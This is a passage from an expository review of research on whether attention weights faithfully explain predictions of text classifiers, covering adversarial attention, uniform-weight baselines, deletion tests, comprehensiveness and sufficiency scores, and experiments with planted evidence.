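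In practice they replace the strict limit with a heavy penalty on any change beyond $\varepsilon$, so they can use an ordinary gradient-based optimiser. They then discard any alternative that exceeds $\varepsilon$ and record the largest JSD among the rest.

For a large share of texts, this figure was close to its maximum of 0.69, which means that the alternative distribution put its weight on almost entirely different words. Concentrated weights were only slightly harder to replace. Every dataset had texts in which one word had a large weight, yet a very different distribution gave the same prediction.

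In the "waste" review, the adversarial heatmap highlights "was" instead of "waste", and the output is 0.01 in both cases. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the output. In the eight other examples they print, the output changes by 0.001 to 0.006.

Some of these examples are less damaging than they look. One bAbI story consists of the sentences "John travelled to the garden" and "Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, explains that the learned weights focus on "garden" in Sandra's sentence, while the adversarial weights focus on "garden" in John's sentence, which is irrelevant to the question. But both sets of weights focus on the correct answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the adversarial examples for question answering select another occurrence of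 the right word, and that this is unsurprising because an LSTM's vector at a position usually still reflects the word there.

The tolerance is also looser than it seems when the model is confident. The output layer converts a score into a probability, and near 0 or 1 the probability changes little even when the score changes a lot. A probability of 0.998 corresponds to a score of about 6.2, and 0.988 to about 4.4. Adversarial weights could therefore reduce the score by more than a quarter and still count as giving the same prediction.

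Jain and Wallace acknowledge another limitation. The model's own attention component might assign the adversarial weights a very low probability, so the experiments show only that other weights would have worked, not that the model would ever have produced them.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter base their main objection on that limitation. A model computes its attention weights with a scoring function whose parameters are learned together with the encoder and the output layer, so these parts depend on each other. Jain and Wallace overwrite the weights after training, which disconnects them from the parameters that produce them. They also search for alternative weights separately for each text, so a single set of parameters may not be able to produce all of them. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's view, Jain and Wallace therefore found adversarial weights for individual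 texts without showing that an adversarial model exists.

The search also has a lot of freedom. An average IMDB review has 179 weights to adjust, while a two-class prediction is a single number, so many different weightings lead to the same result. We should therefore expect the search to succeed, and we can infer little from its success about the weights the model learned. Bibal and colleagues cite a harsher version of this criticism by Ju and colleagues (2021), who argue that the manipulation is meaningless because a model with manipulated weights no longer counts as a trained model.

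These objections work well against the claim that an adversarial heatmap is as good an explanation as the original, because only the original shows weights that the model used. The objections work less well against the shuffling results. If the weights for a text can be moved almost anywhere without affecting the prediction, then that prediction does not depend much on where they were, even if the model would never have put them elsewhere. Ju and colleagues' version of the objection seems too strong, because it would also rule out deleting words, or any other test that puts a model in a state it did not encounter in training.

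Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that an alternative explanation does not refute the original one. In their conference slides, they list three conditions that attention should meet to explain predictions faithfully. It should be necessary for good performance, it should be hard to manipulate, and the weights should still be useful outside the model that learned them. They checked these conditions with four tests of their own, using the same kind of BiLSTM and additive attention as Jain and Wallace, and six of Jain and Wallace's two-class datasets. They left out the ADR tweets because some were no longer available.

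### Uniform weights as a baseline

In the first test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a version of the model that always gives every position the same weight. If attention matters for a dataset, this model should do clearly worse. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
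| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

On the last three datasets, attention makes almost no difference. The gap on 20 Newsgroups is about three posts in a test set of 334. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that such datasets cannot test attention, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If a model can do equally well without learned weights, finding that different weights also work is not evidence against attention as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets from their later tests and kept SST as a borderline case.

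This weakens part of the earlier evidence, because the lowest correlations between attention and gradients in Jain and Wallace's classification tasks came from 20 Newsgroups. But the correlations on AG News were similar to those on IMDB, where attention does help, so removing 20 Newsgroups and AG News would not change the overall result much.

The uniform baseline can identify datasets that are unsuitable for testing whether attention explains predictions, but it cannot establish whether a particular model uses its attention. It shows only that a different model, trained without learned attention, can perform the task. A model trained with attention might still rely on its weights, and a user who sees its heatmaps would still want to know whether they are faithful.

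Attention matters much more in some tasks than in text classification. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) notes that uniform weights make translation models substantially worse, whereas even random weights do very little harm in classification. Bastings and Filippova warn that findings from classification, which received most of the scrutiny, may not carry over to tasks where attention is crucial.

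### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random parameters, so two runs of the same procedure produce models with somewhat different attention weights, even if nobody tries to change them. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that Jain and Wallace needed this variation as a baseline. To measure it, they trained eight models with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting parameters) and compared their attention distributions with those of the base model.

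On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable across seeds, so the adversarial distributions there are unusual. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot from seed to seed, so a high JSD from an adversarial search is less impressive, because retraining the model can also produce large differences.

The baseline is fair, but it also weakens the case for heatmaps. If retraining a model changes which words are highlighted while its performance stays about the same, a doctor who sees one heatmap is seeing only one of several that the same training procedure could have produced. Although each may be faithful to its own model, none can be taken to show which words in the record indicate that a patient does not have diabetes.

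### Giving the weights to a simpler network

The third test checks whether the learned weights are useful outside their model. Wiegreffe and Pinter replace the BiLSTM with a small network that, like Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, has no access to context. They train this network with attention weights that they fix in advance for each text. Weights from the BiLSTM should help the simple network too if they pick out words that carry information about the label.

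They compared four sources of weights, or guides: uniform weights, weights the simple network learned itself, the ordinary BiLSTM's weights, and the weights of an adversarial model from their fourth test. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores.

| Guide | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
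| Weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from an adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the BiLSTM's weights work better than those the simple network learns itself, which work better than uniform weights. The simple network with the BiLSTM's weights also does better than a full BiLSTM with uniform weights, though only by 0.002 on SST. These results are good evidence that the learned weights are not arbitrary.

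These results are weaker evidence that the weights are faithful. The test measures how useful the weights are to a different network, and a word can be good evidence for the label without having much effect on the BiLSTM's prediction. The BiLSTM also computes its weights from the whole text. It could, for example, learn to give "good" a low weight after "not", and the simple network would then benefit from context that it cannot process itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter are careful to describe the result as showing a measure of word importance that does not depend on the model.

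### Training a whole adversarial model

For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the base model's predictions with different attention. Unlike Jain and Wallace's weights, the adversarial weights then come from a single set of learned parameters that has to work for every text. For each text $i$, the adversarial model $a$ and the base model $b$ enter the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as follows:

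$$\mathcal{L}^{(i)} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a^{(i)}, \hat{y}_b^{(i)}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a^{(i)} \,\|\, \alpha_b^{(i)})$$

The first term penalises predictions that differ from those of the base model. The second rewards attention weights that differ from the base model's, especially large weights on words to which the base model gives almost none. The parameter $\lambda$ controls the weight of the second term relative to the first. At $\lambda = 0$ the adversarial model is trained only to imitate the base model's predictions, and a higher $\lambda$ favours more different attention weights even if the predictions change more. The useful values are small, mostly below 0.001, partly because the KL divergence has no upper limit while the TVD cannot exceed 1. The loss does not include the correct labels, so the adversarial model's accuracy comes entirely from imitating the base model.

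The table shows three settings for each dataset: pure imitation, the most accurate adversary with an average JSD above 0.4, and $\lambda = 0.001$. TVD and JSD are averages over the test set.

| Dataset | λ | F1 | TVD from base model | JSD from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| | 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| Anaemia | 0 | 0.936 | 0.008 | 0.056 |
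| | 0.0005 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| | 0.001 | 0.938 | 0.030 | 0.576 |
| SST | 0 | 0.816 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| | 0.000525 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| | 0.001 | 0.815 | 0.038 | 0.623 |
| IMDB | 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| | 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| | 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter plot these results with the JSD on the horizontal axis and the TVD on the vertical axis. Attention is hard to manipulate if the curve climbs steeply from the start, because even a modest change in attention then changes the predictions substantially, and easy to manipulate if the curve stays flat for a long way and rises only near the end. Most of their curves were flat in this way, which they acknowledge supports Jain and Wallace. On SST, the JSD could rise almost without limit with practically no change in the predictions.

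They also found that Jain and Wallace had exaggerated the effect considerably. At the same distance from the original weights, weights found separately for each text changed the predictions much less than those of any trained adversary. In a review containing "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on one arbitrary word. The trained adversary could not move as far from the original weights, and it kept several words at weights above 0.1. Wiegreffe and Pinter later wrote in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* that such alternative weights exist but are not necessarily as common as others had claimed, and that the answer depends on the task and dataset.

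The exaggeration is real, but the results seem to support Jain and Wallace more than this summary suggests. On IMDB, going from pure imitation to $\lambda = 0.001$ raises the average JSD from 0.043 to 0.615, close to the maximum, while F1 falls by only 0.001. Part of the gap between the two methods also comes from how they were compared. Jain and Wallace allowed each prediction to change by at most 0.01, but on three of the four datasets even a model trained only to imitate the base model's predictions missed them by more than that on average.

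The pure imitators also provide some evidence in favour of attention. Their loss did not refer to the base model's attention, yet their weights ended up close to it, with a JSD between 0.04 and 0.10. A model can have very different attention and still make nearly the same predictions, but training did not produce such attention unless the loss rewarded it.

A failed search for an adversary can also be misleading. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, reran the method on four datasets. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between the adversary's predictions and the base model's was 0.01 on AG News, 0.03 on IMDB and 0.08 on SST, but 0.20 on 20 Newsgroups. They attribute the larger difference on 20 Newsgroups to its small training set of 1,426 posts. Attention is hardly needed on that dataset, so the larger difference doesn't show that attention is especially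 hard to manipulate there.

Wiegreffe and Pinter finally argue that the adversarial weights are worse guides than the original ones. In the third test, weights from adversaries trained with $\lambda = 0.001$ lowered the simple network's F1 to 0.592 on SST and 0.700 on IMDB, well below its scores with uniform weights. Anaemia was an exception, which they attribute to its skewed classes and the few indicative words in its positive cases. Those words are hard for an adversary to avoid, and its weights stayed closer to the base model's. They conclude that the adversarial distributions have lost some of what the original model had learned about the data.

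This is a good reason to prefer the original weights to the adversarial ones. But the same result should worry anyone who relies on heatmaps. The adversarial IMDB model has an F1 of 0.905, as good as the base model's, yet its attention weights highlight words that are poor evidence of a review's sentiment. A user couldn't tell this from the model's accuracy. Bibal and colleagues report that researchers have since trained models whose attention weights mislead the people who read them.

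### Must an explanation be unique?

How much these experiments matter depends on whether a decision can have more than one faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to two assumptions about how models reason. Jain and Wallace's experiments rely on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A single decision about a text should then have only one explanation, so two very different heatmaps for it count against using attention to explain it. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation method then fails if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions, which is why Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model.

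Neither assumption is safe. In the review with both "tedious" and "dreadful", one model might base its negative prediction on the first word and another on the second, and each model's heatmap could be accurate. A trained adversary therefore does not prove that the base model's attention is unfaithful. Jain and Wallace avoid this difficulty by keeping a single model, but they have to give it weights that it would never compute. A decisive counterexample would need one model that itself produces two different heatmaps for the same text. A trained classifier normally computes only one set of weights for each text, so uniqueness can only be tested indirectly.

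Naim and Asher defend a version of the uniqueness requirement. They hold that a faithful explanation must support the counterfactual that different attention would have led to a different prediction. That counterfactual is false whenever many distributions lead to the same prediction. They accept that this may be harmless in text classification, where a film review can contain several favourable passages and attention to any one of them would be enough. But they think people would still want to know what the alternative distributions have in common.

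Naim and Asher propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the weighted average. They call the rest efficient attention, and report that the learned and adversarial weights nearly coincide after this change. Weights that produce the same average must have the same efficient attention. But the output layer reduces the average, a long vector, to a single probability, so two sets of weights can give the same prediction through different averages, and their efficient attention need not match. Naim and Asher call the remaining differences negligible. On one of their distance measures, however, the efficient weights differed by between 0.15 and 0.70, while the predictions differed by between 0.01 and 0.17.

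Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that an alternative explanation does not make the original false. The claim that "waste" was among the words the model used is compatible with everything Jain and Wallace found. But their results rule out the stronger claim that the model classified the review as negative because its weight was on "waste" and not elsewhere. Recent papers mostly keep to this narrower conclusion. Sarpong and Commey write that the output does not uniquely identify the attention weights, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* concludes that observing one attention pattern does not prove it was necessary.

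A single counterexample also counts for less if faithfulness is a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg propose. They expect every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation is simpler than the model it describes and so leaves something out. Jain and Wallace suggest using their method to measure how reliable each text's heatmap is, by reporting how far the attention weights can move before the prediction changes by more than the tolerance.

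### Can attention be changed on its own?

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, more radically criticise the whole approach. They apply the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which an explanation shows what would have happened if certain factors had been different. Establishing such an explanation requires a "surgical" intervention, which changes one variable while holding the other relevant ones constant. They argue that attention cannot be changed surgically because it depends on the network's earlier layers, so attention weights alone cannot causally explain a model's behaviour. They reach the same conclusion as Jain and Wallace but reject one of the reasons for it. An adversarial heatmap that looks absurd is not necessarily wrong, because it may reflect a real relationship between unexpected words and the label.

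Their main conclusion is hard to accept for this classifier. Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights and held the encoder's vectors and the output layer fixed. This broke the link between the earlier layers and the weights, but a surgical intervention is supposed to cut a variable off from its usual causes. Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that the resulting combination of vectors and weights would not occur naturally is the only part of the criticism that still stands.

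Interpreting an intervention is harder in larger models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that the same effect can fit several accounts of what a component does, and that later parts of a network can partly compensate for a change. In Jain and Wallace's classifier, only the output layer comes after the attention, so such compensation cannot explain the small effects of shuffling the weights. In a transformer with many layers, a small effect could mean either that the original weights did not matter or that later layers made up for the change.

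Changing attention alone can also change a model's answers. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) examined questions about images that models could answer only with extra internal processing steps. It removed those steps and changed how attention was spread over the image, while keeping the total attention on the image the same. This recovered some of the correct answers, but even an ideal distribution recovered only 49% to 60% of them.

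## Deleting inputs and planting known evidence

Researchers can also test attention in two ways that don't rely on a second importance measure. They can delete the items with the highest attention weights and see whether the prediction changes. Or they can build a dataset in which they know what the model must use, and check whether the model puts its attention weight there.

### Deleting the most attended item

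Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, made their deletions at the attention layer and left the text itself alone. The encoder processes the complete text as usual. They then set the attention weights at a chosen set of positions $R$ to zero and rescale the others so that they sum to 1 again:

$$\alpha'_t = \frac{\alpha_t}{1 - \sum_{s \in R} \alpha_s} \quad \text{for } t \notin R$$

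Deleting "tedious" from the review "tedious overlong film" and rescaling the other two weights to sum to 1 raises them from 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.731 and 0.269. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training, and the output layer might respond to that shrinkage instead of to the missing vector.

The test is deliberately easy to pass. It checks only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors it receives, and ignores what the encoder did to the words beforehand. A heatmap of words has to meet a higher standard, because the encoder's processing affects whether a vector's weight reflects the importance of the word at that position.

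Serrano and Smith tested 24 models, one for each combination of four datasets, two attention designs and three encoder options. On Yahoo Answers, the models sort questions into ten topics. On the other three datasets, they predict the rating of a review, with ten possible ratings on IMDB and five each on Amazon and Yelp. Average length ranges from 73 words on Amazon to 395 on IMDB. Half of the models have one attention layer over all the words. The other half are hierarchical, with one attention layer that combines the words of each sentence and another that combines the sentences, and in these Serrano and Smith tested only the sentence weights. The encoder options are a recurrent encoder much like Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM, a convolutional encoder that combines each input only with its close neighbours, and no encoder.

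They first measured how often the predicted class changed when they deleted the item with the largest weight, and how often it changed when they instead deleted another item chosen at random. The table gives both percentages for three of the six designs, with the highest-weighted item first.

| Dataset | Sentences, recurrent encoder | Words, recurrent encoder | Words, no encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
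| Yahoo Answers | 9.2 / 1.8 | 9.3 / 0.6 | 6.5 / 1.8 |
| IMDB | 14.4 / 3.6 | 14.6 / 0.2 | 27.9 / 0.6 |
| Amazon | 10.3 / 5.4 | 7.9 / 1.1 | 27.3 / 4.1 |
| Yelp | 10.4 / 3.4 | 8.3 / 0.6 | 15.5 / 2.7 |

The highest-weighted item changed the decision more often than the random one in all 24 models. Where the random item had the larger effect on the output, the two weights were usually close. This is evidence in favour of attention, though some of it follows from the arithmetic. Deleting position $i$ moves the weighted average by

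$$h'_\alpha - h_\alpha = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(h_\alpha - h_i)$$

The fraction is about 1.99 for "tedious" and 0.10 for "film", so deleting a word with a large weight tends to have a larger effect, whatever its vector contains. In a text of several hundred words, a randomly chosen word has almost no weight.

The more troubling result is that, with a recurrent encoder, deleting the most attended item left the decision unchanged in 85% to 92% of texts. Even when that item's weight exceeded a randomly chosen item's by 0.4, deleting either one often had nearly the same effect. Serrano and Smith suggest that texts often repeat the evidence. For example, a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic. They still found the result surprising for the hierarchical models, whose attention typically covers ten or fewer sentences.

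### Deleting until the decision changes

If the evidence is repeated, a fair test has to delete several items. Serrano and Smith therefore deleted items in order of attention until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should get there quickly. Ideally they would have compared the number of deletions with the smallest set that changes the decision, but a text of 20 sentences already has more than a million subsets. They compared attention with three other orders instead:

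- a random order;
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, largest first;
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight.

Deleting inputs in order of attention often took fewer deletions than the random order but clearly more than the gradient-based orders. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order found a smaller set than attention for over half of the test texts. In all 16, it found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. Serrano and Smith's argument requires only that smaller sets exist and attention misses them. They don't claim that the gradient finds the smallest possible set.

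Attention does better when only one item is deleted. Serrano and Smith report in an appendix that, in 14 of the 24 models, deleting the item ranked first by attention changed the decision more often than deleting the item ranked first by the gradient. On IMDB with word-level attention and a recurrent encoder, deleting the top item changed the decision 14.6% of the time when items were ranked by attention, 11.0% when ranked by the gradient and 18.5% when ranked by the product of the two. The gradient's overall lead must therefore come from texts where several items have to be deleted to change the decision.

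The criterion also favours the gradient, because the gradient has a sign and measures support for the decision that the deletions are meant to overturn. Attention weights have no sign, so deleting a highly weighted sentence may only strengthen the decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might do better under a looser definition of importance, where an item counts if it pushes the model towards any class. Their result is stronger evidence that attention fails to isolate what supports a decision than that it fails to find influential items.

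Many of the models needed a surprising number of deletions before their decision changed, whatever the order of deletion. With a recurrent encoder and attention over words, the decision often stayed the same until most of the text was gone. An explanation hundreds of words long is of little use to a reader, even if it is accurate. The number of deletions needed fell sharply with the convolutional encoder and further with no encoder, where ordering by attention did about as well as ordering by the gradient, or better. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words across many positions.

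### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Other researchers delete words from the text itself and score the highlighted words as a group. ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, introduced two scores for this purpose. Let $\hat{e}$ be the highlighted words in a text $x$, and let $f$ be the model's confidence in the class it predicts for the full text. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus \hat{e}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(\hat{e}) - f(x)$$

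Comprehensiveness is the drop in a model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is the change in confidence when only those words are kept. These definitions, in which higher is better for both, come from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023). ERASER gives sufficiency the opposite sign. If a model is 90% confident in "negative" for a full review, 40% without the highlighted words and 85% with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is −0.05. Their sum cannot exceed 1 because the confidence on the full text cancels, leaving only the difference between the other two confidences.

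Hsia and colleagues calculated both scores for BERT, a widely used transformer, highlighting the top 10% of each text. The table shows their results on film reviews, before and after a manipulation explained below.

| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness, manipulated | Sufficiency, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | −0.11 | 0.89 | −0.09 |
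| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | −0.08 | 0.83 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.65 | 0.12 |

In the unmanipulated model, attention has the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods, though it is well above random. Its sufficiency is below random, so a randomly chosen tenth of the review preserved BERT's prediction better than the tenth with the most attention. This might be because of a fault in attention or a quirk in how BERT handles fragments.

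When a review's key words are deleted, the model's confidence may drop because evidence is missing or because the text is now unlike anything the model saw in training. The scores do not show which is the cause. Serrano and Smith's procedure partly avoids this problem because their encoder always reads a complete text, but the output layer still receives an average that the model would not have computed.

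Hsia and colleagues showed that an explanation's score on deletion tests can be raised without changing the explanation or the model's predictions. They wrapped BERT with a second network trained to distinguish full reviews, highlighted words alone, and reviews with those words removed. The wrapper passes full reviews to BERT unchanged. It outputs complete confidence in the matching class when given only the highlighted words, and zero confidence in that class when they are missing. Attention's comprehensiveness score rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the highlighted words and the predictions on full reviews stayed the same. Randomly chosen words scored better in the wrapped model than any real explanation method did in the ordinary one.

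The experiment is mainly a warning to anyone who plans to rank methods or models by these scores. It doesn't show that published scores are inflated, because nobody suggests that ordinary models contain such a wrapper. But it does reveal a weakness that affects ordinary models too. Two models can agree on every full text and behave completely differently on fragments, and ordinary training does little to control how a model behaves on fragments.

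One remedy is to delete the highlighted words from the training data and retrain, so that texts with gaps become normal. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) object that this takes a lot of computation and tests a different model from the one in use. They propose training the original model to handle gaps by masking a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each training batch. They tried this on 16 datasets, with a statistical check that masked texts were no longer abnormal for the model. Their method makes deletion much more credible, but only for models trained this way from the start.

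Repeated evidence remains a problem even when deletion works perfectly. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that if either of two features is enough for a prediction, removing one doesn't change the prediction, so that feature wrongly appears useless. Retraining does not help, because the new model can learn to use the other feature and be just as accurate.

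### Planting words that the model must use

Zhou and colleagues instead change the dataset so that they know the correct explanation in advance. Their motivating example is a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and from a specialist cancer centre that stamps its images with the time. The detector may learn to look for the stamp. An explanation method should reveal this, but with real data researchers can't check whether it does, because they don't know what the detector learned.

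Adding a stamp to every cancer image does not make a sufficient test, because the detector could still rely on the tumours. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, which paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds and assumed that an accurate model must be using the background. A model trained on those images was accurate on the backgrounds alone and on the animals alone.

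They therefore first weaken the original evidence by keeping each label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. This limits any two-class model that uses only the original features to an expected accuracy of $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, the labels are random and the original features can't predict them. They then alter each input according to its new label, so any model that clearly exceeds the limit must be using the alterations. With 1,000 test texts and $r = 0.5$, the chance of reaching 97% accuracy without using the alterations is below $10^{-200}$.

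The score for an explanation is the share of its total importance that falls on the altered features. For attention, this is the sum of the weights on the altered words, and it should be close to 1. The altered words of both classes count, because a model can legitimately classify a text as negative because the sign of a positive one is missing.

Zhou and colleagues took 12,000 beer reviews, assigned labels at random, and changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so that only the articles indicated the label. They trained a BiLSTM classifier closely modelled on Wiegreffe and Pinter's. In two further datasets, only the articles in one half of each review indicated the label, and those in the other half were all "a" or all "the" at random. The table gives the average share of attention that these articles received over eleven training runs,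 with the standard deviation, and their share of all words in brackets.

| Location of the evidence | Attention on informative articles | Attention on uninformative articles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% ± 2.4% (7.9%) | none present |
| First half | 15.9% ± 25.7% (4.1%) | 5.9% ± 4.0% (3.8%) |
| Second half | 12.0% ± 8.4% (3.8%) | 12.6% ± 9.3% (4.1%) |

Every model was over 97% accurate, so each must have used the articles, yet about 90% of the attention in the first dataset went to words that gave no information about the label. When the evidence was in the second half, uninformative articles received as much attention as informative ones. The standard deviation in the middle row is large because results varied by chance between runs. One run put almost all its attention on the informative articles, and if Zhou and colleagues had stopped there, attention would have seemed to identify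 the evidence reliably.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention can hardly serve as an explanation for understanding or debugging a model. This seems right for heatmaps of words over a BiLSTM, but the experiment does not show whether the fault lies in attention or in the encoder. The encoder can carry the information in an early "the" to every later position, so a large weight on "hops" may fall on a vector that does contain the evidence. Once the information is everywhere, concentrating the weights also does little to reduce the training loss. They did not test a model without an encoder, which could have distinguished the two possibilities.

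Other methods also failed. In similar tests on bird photographs, SHAP, the best of five post-hoc methods, assigned 69% of its importance to altered areas that covered 40% of the image on average.

### The verdict changes with the model and the task

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted evidence with less change to the data. They left the original texts and labels usable and added 20% more examples, in which invented tokens determine the label. The label could depend on a single token, on a token that counts only when a second one is present, or on the order of two tokens. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they required it to be nearly 100% accurate on new texts containing the tokens, and a model trained on the original data to score 50% on the same texts. Both conditions held for all their models.

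They did not test attention. They tested gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and LIME, on a BiLSTM and on BERT, with two sets of film reviews and one of toxic comments. Their measure was precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method ranks at the very top. Their results matter for attention because they show how little a verdict on one model says about another:

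- The size of the gradient had a precision of at least 0.87 in all nine BERT settings, but only about 0.5 for the BiLSTM on every two-token shortcut.
- The gradient multiplied by the input was perfect for the BiLSTM on single tokens and fell as low as 0.35 on two-token shortcuts. For BERT it never exceeded 0.59.

A method that finds one token of a two-token shortcut and misses the other also scores a precision of 0.5. It may miss the second token because the model ignores it. Every test text with a shortcut contains both tokens, so a BiLSTM that reacted to only one could still be 100% accurate. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by scattering single tokens through the ordinary training texts, where they meant nothing. Integrated Gradients also found both tokens in the same BiLSTM much more reliably, with a precision of up to 0.95, so the gradient probably did miss evidence that the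 model used. But accuracy alone proves only that the model used the planted evidence somehow, not that it used every part as the designer intended.

### Silent failures on unordered sets

In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) avoided the complication of context by using unordered sets of 250 elements and encoding each element separately. A medical example of such a set is many cells from one patient, with a single diagnosis for the whole set. Additive attention then takes a weighted average of the encoded vectors. Elements don't exchange information before the attention layer, so the encoder can't be the cause of a misplaced weight.

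The elements are random points in four dimensions, images of handwritten digits, or protein measurements of real cells from breast tumours. In the simplest task, a set is positive if it contains at least one key element. In the AND task, it must contain elements from both of two key groups, and in the XOR task, from exactly one of the two. The model receives labels only for whole sets.

Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen key element has a higher attention weight than a randomly chosen unimportant one. It is 0.5 when the weights are unrelated to importance and 1 when every key element has a higher weight than every unimportant one. For each task, they picked the five most accurate model configurations and trained each one 100 times. The table gives the average score, and then the percentage of cases with a poor score (below 0.65), for single models and for two ways of averaging.

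| Elements and task | Average score | Poor, single models | Poor, 20 models of one configuration | Poor, 20 models of mixed configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, simple | 0.75 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Points, AND | 0.59 | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Points, XOR | 0.72 | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, simple | 0.80 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, AND | 0.69 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits, XOR | 0.84 | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
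| Cells, simple | 0.76 | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells, AND | 0.75 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells, XOR | 0.77 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

Attention usually favored the key elements, far more clearly than in the beer reviews. But a minority of models classified the sets well while their attention missed the key elements, which Haab and colleagues call silent failures. Accuracy alone does not identify these models. On the simple task with points, every model reached 100% validation accuracy, yet in one configuration the attention scores of the best and worst runs differed by 0.74. The correlation between accuracy and attention score was 0.12 or less in seven of the nine tasks. In the other two, AND and XOR with points, it was 0.50 and 0.65.

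In the failed models that Haab and colleagues plotted, attention was nearly uniform over most of the data, which suggests that these models did not need it. In the simple task with points, key elements centre on 1 in each dimension and the others on 0, and about half of a positive set consists of key elements. An unweighted average would be near 0.5 for a positive set and near 0 for a negative one, with a random error of less than 0.1. A network can therefore classify the sets perfectly with equal weights, just as Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform models could classify news articles. Its weights accurately reflect what it used, but they will still mislead a researcher who uses them to look for important cells.

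Haab and colleagues' remedy is to train 20 models and average their attention weights. With mixed configurations, this removed the poor cases in seven of the nine tasks. In the AND task, 15.3% of the averages were still poor with points and 6.0% with digits. Averaging models of a single configuration was less reliable and failed badly for some configurations. Haab and colleagues suspect that averaging does not help when the models disagree about which elements matter, and suggest a majority vote instead.

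A score above 0.65 is still modest, so "not poor" does not mean "reliable". Averaging also changes what the weights explain. The average over 20 models is a better guide than any single model for a biologist looking for the cells that indicate a dangerous tumour. It is not a better guide for a doctor who wants to know why one particular model gave a diagnosis, because that model may be among the failures.

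### From planted evidence to natural data

Planted evidence is simpler than real evidence. A real review rarely has one decisive feature while everything else is noise, and when several features contribute, there is often no defined correct way to divide importance among them. Haab and colleagues faced this problem even in their artificial tasks. For AND and XOR, they had to decide to count both groups as important, although a set can fail the XOR test because of what it contains or what it lacks.

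In *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, Serrano (2024) tested how well results transfer for two gradient-based methods on three language models with 7 billion parameters each. In one test, the known evidence was grammatical, such as a plural subject that requires a plural verb. In another, it was a book's title, which was needed to name the main character. Serrano measured what share of the preceding text a reader would have to go through, in order of importance, before reaching a piece of evidence.

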